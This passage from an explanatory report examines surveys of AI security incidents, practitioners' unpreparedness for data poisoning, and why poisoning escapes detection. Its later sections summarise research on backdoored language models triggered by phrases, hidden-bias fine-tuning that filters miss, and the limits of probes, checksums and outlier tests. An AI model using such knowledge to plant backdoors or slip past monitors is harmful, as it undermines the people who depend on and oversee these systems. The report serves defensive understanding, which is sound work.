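Most of these sponsors sell something that an organisation worried about AI might buy. When the research and advisory company IANS (2026) published its own survey of 113 heads of security, Steve Martano of the recruitment firm Artico Search complained that most data on AI risk comes from vendors and "inevitably reflects the supply side of the equation". A sponsor can get a high figure without inventing anything if it defines an incident broadly, surveys people who are already interested in the subject and puts the largest result in the headline.

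A sponsor can also interpret a "no" as an undetected "yes". Kiteworks found that 65% of organisations had discovered employees using unapproved AI tools with sensitive data. About a third had found no such use, which Kiteworks attributed to a lack of detection. That may be correct, but if a "no" is interpreted this way, no answer could count against the claim that the problem is widespread.

Vendors sometimes publish results that do not suit them. IO, for example, reported that the share of organisations with deepfake incidents had fallen from 33% to 20% in a year. A sponsor's interest is therefore a reason to check the survey's question and sample, but it does not by itself show that a figure is wrong.

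IO describes its sample by job title, country and interview date, but does not say how Censuswide recruited the respondents or how many people declined. Censuswide probably used an opt-in panel. A random sample of 3,001 managers would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, but that figure does not apply to an opt-in panel.

Many respondents also do not know whether they have been attacked. In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, 31% did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the past 12 months. Check Point found that 24% could not confirm whether they had experienced an incident, because they lacked visibility into their systems. Another 54% reported an incident, which leaves about 22% who could say that they had not had one. A survey that offers only "yes" and "no" would force the uncertain group to guess.

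What people know may also depend on their seniority. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,878 IT and security practitioners for the software company OpenText and asked whether their organisations had tools or processes to respond to misuse resulting in data leakage and prompt injection. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 65% of top executives said yes, but only 35% of staff and technicians did. If both groups were describing the same organisations, and each executive were paired with a staff member or technician from the same one, at least 30% of the pairs would disagree, and one person in each of those pairs would be wrong.

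Executives may know of a contract or an outside service that technicians have never needed, or they may have approved a purchase that technicians know does not work. The technicians' answer is probably the better guide to what would happen in the first hour of an incident, since they would have to find and use the tools. Although the question was not about poisoning or having a plan, the thirty-point gap suggests that a survey that recruited mainly executives could give almost twice the result of one that recruited mainly technicians, even if nothing else differed.

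The surveys give mixed evidence on whether organisations that know more about their security report more attacks. In Cognizant's sample, the incident rate was highest, at 93%, among organisations whose security function is led by a chief information security officer. Cognizant explains this by saying that organisations that look for attacks find more of them. But the rate was 71% among organisations with complete visibility into their AI systems, below the average of 83%, and Cognizant treats this as a benefit of good security. Kroll also found that the rate fell as security improved, from 89% among organisations with very low security maturity to 54% among those with very high maturity.

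Good security may both prevent attacks and detect more of those that still happen. A reported rate reflects both effects, so either a high or a low figure can be presented as a sign of competence.

### Two ways to reach 25%

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the true share of respondents whose organisation has been attacked. Let *s* be the chance that a victim knows about the attack and says so, and *f* the chance that a non-victim reports an attack anyway. The reported rate *r* is then

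*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term covers victims who report an attack, and the second covers false reports. At the bank, *s* would be low if a fraudster had shifted the model a little at each retraining without anyone noticing. A false report could come from a head of security who blamed poisoning when the model had deteriorated because customers changed their habits.

Two invented cases, with inputs that come from no survey, give almost the same result:

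| | True rate *p* | Victims who report *s* | Non-victims who report *f* | Reported rate *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks are rare | 2% | 30% | 25% | 0.6% + 24.5% = 25.1% |
| Attacks are common | 60% | 40% | 3% | 24.0% + 1.2% = 25.2% |

About 2% of the reports are true in the first case and about 95% in the second. The true rates differ by a factor of thirty, but the reported rate alone is not enough to tell the cases apart. Interviewing more people would make the estimate of *r* more precise but would not help to determine *p*. Rearranging the formula gives *p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), so the true rate could be calculated if *s* and *f* were known, but none of these surveys has measured them for attacks on AI.

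A false-report rate of 25% may seem too high, and the survey by Grosse and colleagues gives a rough idea of a realistic rate. Ten of their 139 participants reported a circumvention that turned out to be a data breach or an ordinary attack, and nine more gave no usable details. Counting every yes answer as an attack on machine learning would therefore have included false reports from between 7% and 14% of the sample. These participants had not necessarily made a mistake, since the question was broad, but the effect on the count is the same. Most of them knew machine learning well. Security managers who know it less well might give more false reports, although a question that names poisoning should produce fewer.

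The researchers also included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it clearly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it. This question measured concern, but a similar test would work for reported attacks. If a survey listed a fictitious attack among the real ones, the share of respondents who claimed to have suffered it would give a rough estimate of *f*.

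### The case against cybercrime surveys

Florêncio and Herley, both then at Microsoft Research, made much the same complaint about earlier surveys in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). They examined estimates of losses from phishing and identity theft, and judged them "so compromised and biased that no faith whatever can be placed in their findings".

They argue that if 1% of people are victims of a rare event and another 1% habitually make things up, up to half of the positive answers may be invented. In the formula above, this is *p* = 1%, *s* = 100% and *f* = 1%. A bigger sample does not help, because the number of liars grows along with the number of victims.

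They also show that surveys overestimate rare events when victims are more willing than others to take part. The estimated rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the ratio of victims' response rate to that of non-victims, so if victims are five times as likely to respond, the estimate is about five times too high. The formula for *r* does not account for this, because its *p* describes only the people who answered. Florêncio and Herley suspected such a bias in a 2007 phishing survey by the research company Gartner, whose victim rate was ten times that of estimates made without surveys. AI surveys may have the same weakness. Nine people contacted by Grosse and colleagues declined after looking at the questionnaire, because they felt they knew too little, had not come across the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field.

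The paper's most dramatic examples concern financial losses. A few victims bear most of the losses, so a few answers can determine the total. In a survey of 1,000 people meant to represent 200 million, each dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the national estimate, and a single claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission excluded two doubtful answers from its 2006 identity theft survey. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. Such errors do not cancel out, because respondents can overstate a loss by any amount but cannot report one below zero.

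This last criticism matters little for a rate such as IO's, because one false yes among 3,001 answers changes the result by only about 0.03 percentage points. It matters more for average costs, such as IBM's figure of $6 million for an AI-enabled breach, since a few enormous losses can pull up an average. Florêncio and Herley recommend discarding any loss estimate published without the median (the middle value) or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are. Their points about false reports, unequal response, vague categories and sponsors with an interest still apply to rates of attack. Their verdict is fair if the aim is to find out how many organisations have had their data poisoned, but it goes too far if it means that nothing can be learned from surveys.

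### The regulator's review of the Breaches Survey

DSIT's Breaches Survey avoids some of these problems because it uses a random sample and publishes its questionnaire, but it gives no rate for attacks on AI. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, reviewed the survey for the first time in its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026). It found the statistics clear, insightful and impartially presented, and praised the follow-up interviews, which show how organisations understand and respond to cyber risks.

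The regulator's main criticism was that the confidence intervals and the information on how well the sample represents the population are too complex for users to understand fully how uncertain the estimates are. It recommended that DSIT state the margin of error plainly, show the total size of each population beside the sample size, and look for ways to shorten the very long bulletin. It plans to discuss progress with DSIT by December 2026.

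These criticisms concern presentation and are much milder than those of Florêncio and Herley. But a margin of error, however clearly it is presented, covers only the chance variation that comes from surveying a sample. If businesses had missed most attacks, or mistaken other faults for attacks, a random sample would reproduce their errors.

### When a trend can be trusted

Some critics of security surveys still see a use for them. In *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2011), a colleague of Florêncio and Herley who had dismissed such surveys in a book proposed "perhaps, a small exception". A natural candidate is a survey that repeats a question every year. The argument is that even if the figures are too high or too low, the same errors recur each time, so a change in the answers reflects a real change.

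The formula implies that if *s* and *f* stay the same, the change in the reported rate equals the change in the true rate multiplied by (*s* − *f*). The reported change is therefore in the right direction as long as victims are more likely than non-victims to report an attack, but it is smaller than the true change. In the invented case where attacks are common, a rise in the true rate from 60% to 70% would lift the reported rate by 3.7 points, which two random samples of 3,000 could detect. In the case where attacks are rare, a rise from 2% to 4% would lift the reported rate by only 0.1 points, which is too little for samples of that size to detect.

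*s* and *f* are unlikely to stay the same for attacks on AI. News coverage may raise *f* by leading more people to suspect poisoning when a model goes wrong. In the case where attacks are rare, a rise in *f* from 25% to 30% would add about five points to the reported rate, even if there were no more attacks. Better monitoring would raise *s*, and more skilful attackers would lower it. The fall in deepfake incidents that IO reported could mean that there were fewer deepfakes or that they had become harder to recognise.

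Comparisons between years also require the same wording and sample. HiddenLayer (2025) reported that 74% of organisations definitely knew of an AI breach, up from 67% the year before. The previous year's headline figure had been 77%, presumably because it included companies that were less certain. Comparing the headlines would therefore suggest a fall of three points instead of the reported rise of seven. Even if the samples of 150 and 250 were random, that rise could easily be chance, since the margin of error on the change is about nine points.

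In IO's survey, the share of managers who were very confident that they could handle a major cyber incident fell from 61% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. Sampling error cannot explain a fall this large, since the margin on the change would be only about 2.5 points with random samples of 3,000. But IO describes the two samples differently. The 2025 description covers cyber and information security managers and names no industries, while the 2026 one covers only cyber security managers, in a list of industries that includes education, finance and healthcare. If the people surveyed also changed, that may explain some of the fall in confidence. IO could test this by comparing only managers with the same job titles in the same industries in both years.

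## Why do so many organisations have no plan?

Researchers who question practitioners at length keep finding the same causes. Many people who build models have never heard of data poisoning, few organisations have made anyone responsible for it, and ordinary attacks such as phishing seem more urgent. These studies mostly asked about defences and rarely about response plans, but an organisation that has never considered an attack is unlikely to have planned for one. For some organisations, having no separate plan is a sensible choice.

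### The first interviews

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. The organisations had relatively mature machine-learning projects and ten were in cyber security, so they should have been better prepared than most.

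The interviewers asked each organisation which attack on a list would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, more than any other attack, and four chose backdoors, which attackers often plant by poisoning. Six chose model theft, and seven chose attacks that reveal training data through the model's answers. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack.) The researchers thought the Tay episode might explain the interest in poisoning, and one financial technology company mentioned Tay when describing its worries.

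Few of these organisations had acted on their concern. All 28 said the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about protection, 22 said they lacked the right tools. The paper's introduction gives this result as 25 out of 28, which does not match its table.

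Siva Kumar and colleagues report that security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to an attack on a model, and that neither security analysts nor developers knew what to expect from such an attack. One bank wanted to protect the client and employee data in its models but admitted that it had no plan to do so. The study did not count how many organisations had response plans.

The researchers also explained why such a plan would be hard to write. A responder has to work out what an attack affects and then contain it. With ransomware, this means finding the machines connected to the infected one and taking them off the network. A model is harder to isolate, because other systems may depend on its output. It was also unclear which evidence to collect (the model file, the training data, past queries), or how to check that a repaired model worked as well as the old one and no longer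 had its weakness. In 2020, an organisation that wanted a playbook had little to copy. That excuse is weaker now that the Coalition for Secure AI has published a sample playbook for poisoned training data.

### Later studies

Two later studies used long interviews: *Industrial practitioners’ mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) and *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). Grosse and colleagues sent out the two questionnaires described earlier, which 139 and 271 people answered. The most recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is also the smallest.

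| Study | Who took part | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Developers and security staff at 28 organisations | Interviews | No start-ups; many security companies |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 practitioners | Interviews | Small companies only |
| Grosse and colleagues, first survey | 139 practitioners | Questionnaire with room for written answers | Volunteers |
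| Mink and colleagues | 21 data scientists and engineers | Interviews averaging 80 minutes | Nearly all from the freelancing site Upwork |
| Grosse and colleagues, second survey | 271 practitioners, April to July 2023 | Multiple-choice questionnaire | Volunteers |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals and, separately, 15 students | Questionnaires; the students also tried two security puzzles | Very few people, some from a security conference |

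None of these studies used a probability sample, so they are better at identifying causes than at measuring how common each one is. Mink and colleagues took the precaution of leaving security out of their job advertisement, so their participants were less likely to have come forward because they were already interested in the subject.

The early ranking of attacks has held up fairly well. In the survey of 139 people, poisoning again received the highest average rating for relevance. But Grosse and colleagues always asked about poisoning first and could not rule out that respondents rated later attacks lower because they were tired.

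### Low awareness

Nearly half of the 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed did not know that attacks on machine learning existed, and only one had ever put a defence in place. In the survey of 139 people, 28.7% reported knowing about such attacks, 34.5% about security and 82% about machine learning. These figures may overstate participants' knowledge, since the questionnaire counted anyone who had taken a lecture or intensive course. Both studies support the 2020 finding that few people know about these attacks. Grosse and colleagues could not confirm another early impression, that practitioners saw such attacks as futuristic, but two or three years had passed between the surveys.

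Mink and colleagues traced practitioners' ignorance of attacks on models to how they learn. Machine learning changes so fast that people mainly study what a project, employer or degree requires, which almost never includes these attacks. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had encountered the attacks at university, but none could describe a defence concretely. Others had heard of them by chance, from a podcast or on social media. The main exception was a data scientist in defence work, whose team had to convince its data suppliers that these attacks happen.

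People who have heard of the attacks may still misunderstand them. One participant, who managed data science at a bank, thought the security team would stop an attack before it reached the models. But a customer with permission to query a model may be able to extract training data without breaking into anything. Someone who believes the security team already covers this risk has no reason to ask for a plan.

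People who know about attacks on machine learning seem to work at better-prepared organisations. In the survey of 139, they reported an average of 3.45 security measures for AI at their organisations, compared with 2.72 among the others. The statistical support for this difference is uncertain, because the paper's main text gives a *p*-value of 0.0024 and its appendix gives 0.05. Causation could also run the other way, if worried organisations are more likely to train their staff.

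Kakkad and colleagues found that professionals who had studied or worked in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. This agrees with the other studies but adds little support. With only 12 people, one or two different answers could change the result, and neither security finding (*p* = 0.017 and 0.035) would remain significant after the usual correction for six comparisons. Work experience in machine learning narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.056). The paper appeared in 2026, but the researchers recruited some of these professionals at a conference in 2023, so it provides little evidence about awareness today.

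The study's results for students are more encouraging. Of the 15 students, all security enthusiasts, nine had learned about attacking websites from capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles, but only one had learned about attacking machine learning this way. The students then tried to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would stop recognising a particular cookie. Afterwards, more of them rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. A short exercise can apparently make the connection clear, but the researchers measured opinions on the same day and did not test whether anyone later worked differently.

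### Data scientists and security staff who do not share the work

The same bank manager told Mink and colleagues that the security team was "relatively isolated" and that the two teams had never worked on a project together. Siva Kumar and colleagues had earlier found that security analysts had little insight into how machine-learning systems operated.

The machine-learning staff also had gaps in their knowledge of each other's work. Several data scientists did not know how their data had been gathered or what protected it, and a data engineer knew little about the models that would use his data. Some treated data from a client as internal and therefore safe, without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

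This matters because poisoning involves several teams. At the bank in the earlier example, a corrupted label might come from a dispute reviewer, enter the model through the data scientists' weekly retraining, and first show up as complaints to customer service. Each team would see only part of the attack, and a plan written by one team would probably leave out people the others need.

Bieringer and colleagues found that the practitioners they studied often confused ordinary security with attacks on machine learning. This confusion could make it easier to assume that a general security plan already covers the models.

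### Unclear ownership

Only one of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed knew of a team dedicated to handling attacks on machine learning. When asked who should deal with such attacks, participants named the security staff, the IT department, web developers or the owner of the company. Some of the participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study also saw the problem as somebody else's.

ISACA's 2026 AI poll suggests that the uncertainty extends to AI in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack*, 28% of respondents said board-level executives were accountable for AI, 18% named the chief information or technology officer, and 13% named the chief information security officer. Another 20% did not know who was accountable.

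A small company and a bank can reasonably give the task to different people, so the variety of job titles is not a problem in itself. The 20% are more worrying, though some of them may work at organisations where the answer is clear to everyone who needs it. The person who is accountable may also be unable to respond to an incident. A board member can answer for a bank's fraud model without knowing which records went into last week's training, so a plan has to name someone who does know. Only 43% of ISACA's respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 27% had little or no confidence.

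### Reliance on suppliers

Ten of the 28 organisations in the 2020 study bought machine learning as a service, and 16 used ready-made software frameworks. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that organisations seemed to pass responsibility for security to the provider. This is plausible, but their evidence is one quoted respondent, who expected the service to come with robust algorithms, and they did not count how many others agreed. They also report that many security analysts wrongly assumed widely used frameworks had already been tested against such attacks.

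Some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed took a similar view and said they would first look for protection in their cloud platform or programming library. Suppliers also provide many of the models. In the survey of 271 participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% used no third-party models.

A supplier can check its own training data and repair its own model, but it usually cannot tell which of a customer's decisions a poisoned model has affected, or whether someone has tampered with the records the customer used for fine-tuning. An organisation that leaves everything to its supplier therefore has nobody to check for either problem.

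### Lack of tools, time and money

The 2020 complaint about tools came up again three years later, when none of Mink and colleagues' participants knew of any ready-made defence. But some tools already existed. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention three software libraries for testing models against attacks, although they wanted such tools to cover more kinds of attack. The shortage is therefore partly a lack of awareness and partly a problem of quality, since participants found research papers hard to understand and their results hard to reproduce.

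Time and money were scarce too. One participant said his project schedules were so tight that there was no time or energy for defences. The data scientist in defence work thought adequate protection would take three or four expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and a participant who worked on financial forecasts said a bank would not accept the lower accuracy because it would lose money.

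These objections apply more strongly to technical defences than to response plans. A plan does not make a model less accurate, and writing one takes staff time rather than a new team of specialists, though security staff also need that time for their other work.

### More pressing ordinary threats

"Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", one security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues. Grosse and colleagues' survey of 139 people supports this early finding. Before naming any attack, they asked participants to describe the most pressing security challenges in their AI work. They classified 21 of the concerns as attacks on machine learning and 35 as ordinary security problems, such as controlling who has access. The largest group, 52 concerns, was about data, but many of these answers were too vague to show whether the person had an attack on a model in mind.

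About half of the participants (49.6%) rated their organisation's risk of an attack on its AI in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. Organisations tended to have more security measures for AI if they had already experienced an incident, had more advanced AI projects, or were rated by participants as being at higher risk. Organisation size made no significant difference. The questionnaire included "incident response" as a measure, but the paper gives only the number of measures that organisations had, not how many organisations had each one.

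This pattern suggests that organisations prepare when they see a reason to, and that a lack of resources is not the only obstacle. An organisation without a plan may have looked at the risk and decided it was small.

### When a separate plan may not be worth its cost

Grosse and colleagues point out that a defence makes economic sense only if it costs less than the attack's expected damage. A response plan does not prevent an attack, so the relevant benefit is the share of the damage it would avoid. If *C* is the yearly cost of the plan, *p* the chance of an attack in a year, *L* the loss from an attack and *r* the share of that loss that the plan would save, the plan is worth having when

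*C* < *p* × *r* × *L*

Suppose that a separate poisoning plan, with regular exercises, would cost the bank €20,000 a year, and that it would halve the €400,000 loss from an attack. These numbers are invented, although the loss is close to the highest average in the Italian simulation for attackers without complete knowledge. The plan would pay for itself only if the chance of an attack were above 10% a year. Adding a few pages on poisoning to the general response plan might cost €2,000 a year and prevent perhaps a quarter of the loss, so it would pay for itself at any chance above 2%. A risk too low to justify a separate plan may therefore still justify covering poisoning in the general one.

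Many practitioners have specific reasons for thinking that *p* is low. In the survey of 139, the most common reason for calling poisoning irrelevant was that outsiders could not reach the training data (14 answers). Others said that the attack did not fit their use of AI (9) or doubted that anyone would want to carry it out (8). One participant's organisation collected all its training data in its own clinical studies, which would make the data hard for a stranger to corrupt.

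The survey of 271 participants gives this position some support. In it, 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data, and only 6.6% said it was public. Academic papers on poisoning usually assume that the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the data. Grosse and colleagues used the share of data taken from public sources as a rough measure of what an outsider could alter, and fewer than 10.7% of participants had a share in that range. A security manager who reads such a paper and concludes the attack would not work at their company may well be right.

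Closed training data can still be poisoned. Among participants whose data was closed to third parties, 47.1% used no data from public sources, but at least 42% used some, which an attacker could alter before the organisation collects it. Some published attacks need to poison less than 3% of the data. An organisation that fine-tunes a supplier's model may also inherit poisoning from it.

The question about third parties also left out employees and clients, whom Grosse and colleagues counted as having access from inside the company. The bank could truthfully answer that no third party can reach its training data, even though its customers create records with every payment and its dispute reviewers choose some of the labels. The best-described case of poisoning in the survey of 139 involved this kind of insider. The partner company's staff sabotaged their labelling work.

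An organisation that only sends questions to an outside AI service therefore has the strongest case for having no separate plan, since it has no training set to poison. A company that trains a model on data it collects and checks itself can make a similar case, if it trusts the people who handle the data. The case is much weaker for the bank, which retrains every week on records that outsiders help to create.

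It also applies only to organisations that have weighed the risk. Practitioners who had never heard of attacks on machine learning could not have done so, and in the survey of 271, people who knew about AI security were no more likely than others to report that their data was closed. Mink and colleagues advise companies to watch the risk and be ready to respond if necessary, but do not recommend particular defences for everyone. Following this advice requires at least deciding who is responsible for it.

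## Why would poisoned training data go unnoticed?

An organisation could miss an attack even if it has put someone in charge of the risk. Poisoned records can arrive through a channel open to outsiders, they contain no malicious program, and a model trained on them can score as well as before on standard tests. Researchers have developed several ways to look for poisoning directly, but each catches only some attacks, and most also flag accidental faults.

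### The route of a poisoned payment

Security monitoring mostly looks for signs of intrusion, such as a login from an unusual place, known malware or a large transfer of data out of the network. A fraudster can poison the bank's model with card payments without producing any of these signs. Each payment arrives through the card network like any other, and its record contains no code for antivirus software to inspect and nothing a format check would reject. If the bank misses the fraud, it labels the payment as legitimate in its own training data.

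After an attacker poisons the training data, the retraining script still runs on schedule, from its usual account, on its usual database, so the logs look the same as in any other week. A dispute reviewer bribed to change labels would leave equally little trace, because changing labels is part of the job.

Before release, the bank tests the new model, typically on recent records that it kept out of the training set, and averages the results over all payments. The thirty victims in the Italian simulation were about 0.05% of all customers. If they made a typical number of transfers, a model that misjudged all of those transfers would lose only about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. The test records may also have the same wrong labels as the training records. If the bank has recorded a fraud as legitimate and the new model approves it, the test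 counts the approval as correct.

A backdoor is even harder to catch this way, because the test records are unlikely to contain the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that backdoors preserve accuracy on clean data, whereas flipped labels lower performance overall. Poisoning that lowers overall performance is therefore the easiest to notice, although the bank might blame the drop on something else.

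Ordinary monitoring still has some value, because an outsider who wants to switch labels in the database has to break in first and may set off an alarm. But the alarm would not show which labels had changed.

### Small doses in large datasets

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large dataset stops a few bad records from affecting a large language model (LLM). The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

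The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks caused rises of more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherently.

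The same team fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean data. Phrases similar to the trigger rarely set off the behaviour, so a tester who guessed nearly the right phrase would probably miss it.

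These results do not show that 250 documents would be enough to corrupt a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. They also chose simple behaviours, and a more complex one might need more examples. The number also does not apply to the bank's fraud model, which is a different kind of model trained on a different kind of data.

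A poisoned model can pass standard tests even without a trigger. AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient safety site, summarised the *Nature Medicine* paper *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* in 2025. In the paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack that planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team works, the dataset was the Pile, a large collection of text, and corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The most popular open-source benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models.

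A likely reason poisoned training data goes unnoticed is that benchmarks contain a fixed set of questions, few of which cover the corrupted topics. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, supports this explanation. Versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored close to clean versions on three medical benchmarks.

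Alber and colleagues did better by checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the malicious content. But the method depends on a list of known facts, and the bank has no such list for checking whether yesterday's payments were legitimate.

### The odds of finding a poisoned record by hand

Suppose that the bank's training set has a million records, of which 250 are poisoned, and that an analyst inspects 1,000 of them at random. The chance that any one record is clean is 1 − 0.00025, so the chance of finding at least one poisoned record is

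1 − (1 − 0.00025)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned record, the analyst would have to inspect about 12,000 records (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99975 ≈ 11,981). At half a minute each, this would take 100 hours. A bank could manage that before an important release but would struggle to do so every week.

The calculation assumes that the analyst recognises a poisoned record on sight. If the analyst recognises only a share *q* of them, the chance of success after *n* inspections falls to 1 − (1 − 0.00025*q*)ⁿ:

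| Share of poisoned records the analyst recognises | Chance of finding one in 1,000 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | About 12,000 |
| 50% | 12% | About 24,000 |
| 10% | 2.5% | About 120,000 |

For many attacks, the share of poisoned samples that reviewers notice could be close to zero. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a paper on models that summarise text, describes poisoned samples as "visually indistinguishable from clean data". An analyst would find it just as hard to spot a payment that a fraudster has designed to look normal.

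With 250 poisoned records, reviewers must inspect about 1.2% of a dataset to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, so the work grows in proportion to the dataset's size. The training set for Souly and colleagues' largest model would contain about 155 million documents if they were all as long as the poisoned ones, and reviewers would have to read over 1.8 million of them. Only automated checks are practical at that scale.

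### Checksums and signed sources

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature also shows who approved a particular version. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US National Security Agency and other agencies, recommends both. The agencies advise organisations to abort the training run and audit the data if a training database fails its certificate check.

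This works well against tampering that happens after the data is recorded. If the bank signs each day's labels, an intruder who later edits the stored labels will cause a mismatch. Checksums also protect image datasets from attackers who buy expired domains and replace the images, provided the compiler recorded a checksum for each image when listing the web addresses.

A checksum cannot show that data was already bad when someone recorded it. The fraudster's payment was misleading from the moment the bank stored it, so its checksum will always match. Similarly, Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so someone can make a false edit just before a copy is made. If the official copy includes that edit, its checksum will still be correct. The guidance cites an analysis that found attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

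Signatures have the same limit, because a bribed dispute reviewer would sign false labels with a valid key. Text gathered from the web may have no original version to check against, and honest owners often change their pages.

### Outlier tests on the data

The agencies also recommend finding records that differ statistically from the rest and removing them before training. This is difficult because poisoned records are so rare. A filter that found all 250 poisoned records in the million but also flagged 5% of the clean ones would flag about 50,000 records, of which only 0.5% would be poisoned.

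Deleting all 50,000 outliers might do little harm to a model that learns from ordinary text. It would do more harm to the bank's model, because genuine frauds are also rare and unusual, and a filter could remove the examples that the model most needs.

A filter may also miss the poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on short answers to everyday questions. The answers carried a hidden bias towards a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, without openly mentioning it. One answer, for instance, described an API as "A software intermediary". The researchers then asked each model in 50 different ways to name its favourite and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never did.

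In the main tests, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same as the share of clean examples they flagged by mistake. The same filters did catch every example of an older backdoor attack that inserted a strange word into the text. One filter was a language model that the researchers had told exactly how the new attack worked and what its target was. After it removed everything it judged suspicious, GPT-4.1 still named the UK 56% of the time.

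Draganov and colleagues also converted the examples into lists of numbers and searched these for outliers and clusters using standard methods. When they filtered the data with one of these methods, Isolation Forest, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target between 32% and 76% of the time, depending on the target. A classifier trained on actual samples of the poison did somewhat better, but it stopped only one attack out of four, and a real defender would not have such samples. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, who did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

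An important weakness of this attack is that its strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, and most tests poisoned the whole dataset. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number mattered instead, but their poisoned documents contained conspicuous gibberish. Neither experiment therefore demonstrates an attack that both needs little poisoned data and is hard to notice. *Phantom Transfer* matters most to an organisation that takes a complete fine-tuning dataset from one supplier, because a dishonest supplier could poison all of it.

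*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* proposes looking for examples that influence the trained model unusually strongly, rather than ones that look unusual, because an attacker wants each poisoned example to have as much effect as possible. This should suit attacks that use a few powerful examples, but it seems less suited to an attack like Draganov and colleagues', where the effect presumably builds up across thousands of examples.

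### Tests on the model's internal activations

Other methods examine the trained model. As a model processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A backdoor may leave a recognisable pattern in these activations when the input contains the trigger. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a pattern.

Probes have worked very well in the laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment on language models with planted backdoors, in which probes scored above 99% on AUROC, meaning that when given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it was not, they ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. Some worked even though they were built from examples without the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models that switched from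 English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The models' internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

In both cases, however, the researchers knew that the model had a backdoor. The Inria team identified the features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do. A probe that detects one backdoor may also fail to detect another. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, which it calls Trojans. The researchers found that probes could detect Trojans in language models, but the results depended significantly on how the test models' developers had inserted the Trojans.

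A probe that responds to triggered inputs can't detect anything until one arrives, so the bank would have to run it on live payments as well as in testing. The bank would also need access to the model's internals, which suppliers of online AI services rarely provide.

### Searches for triggers

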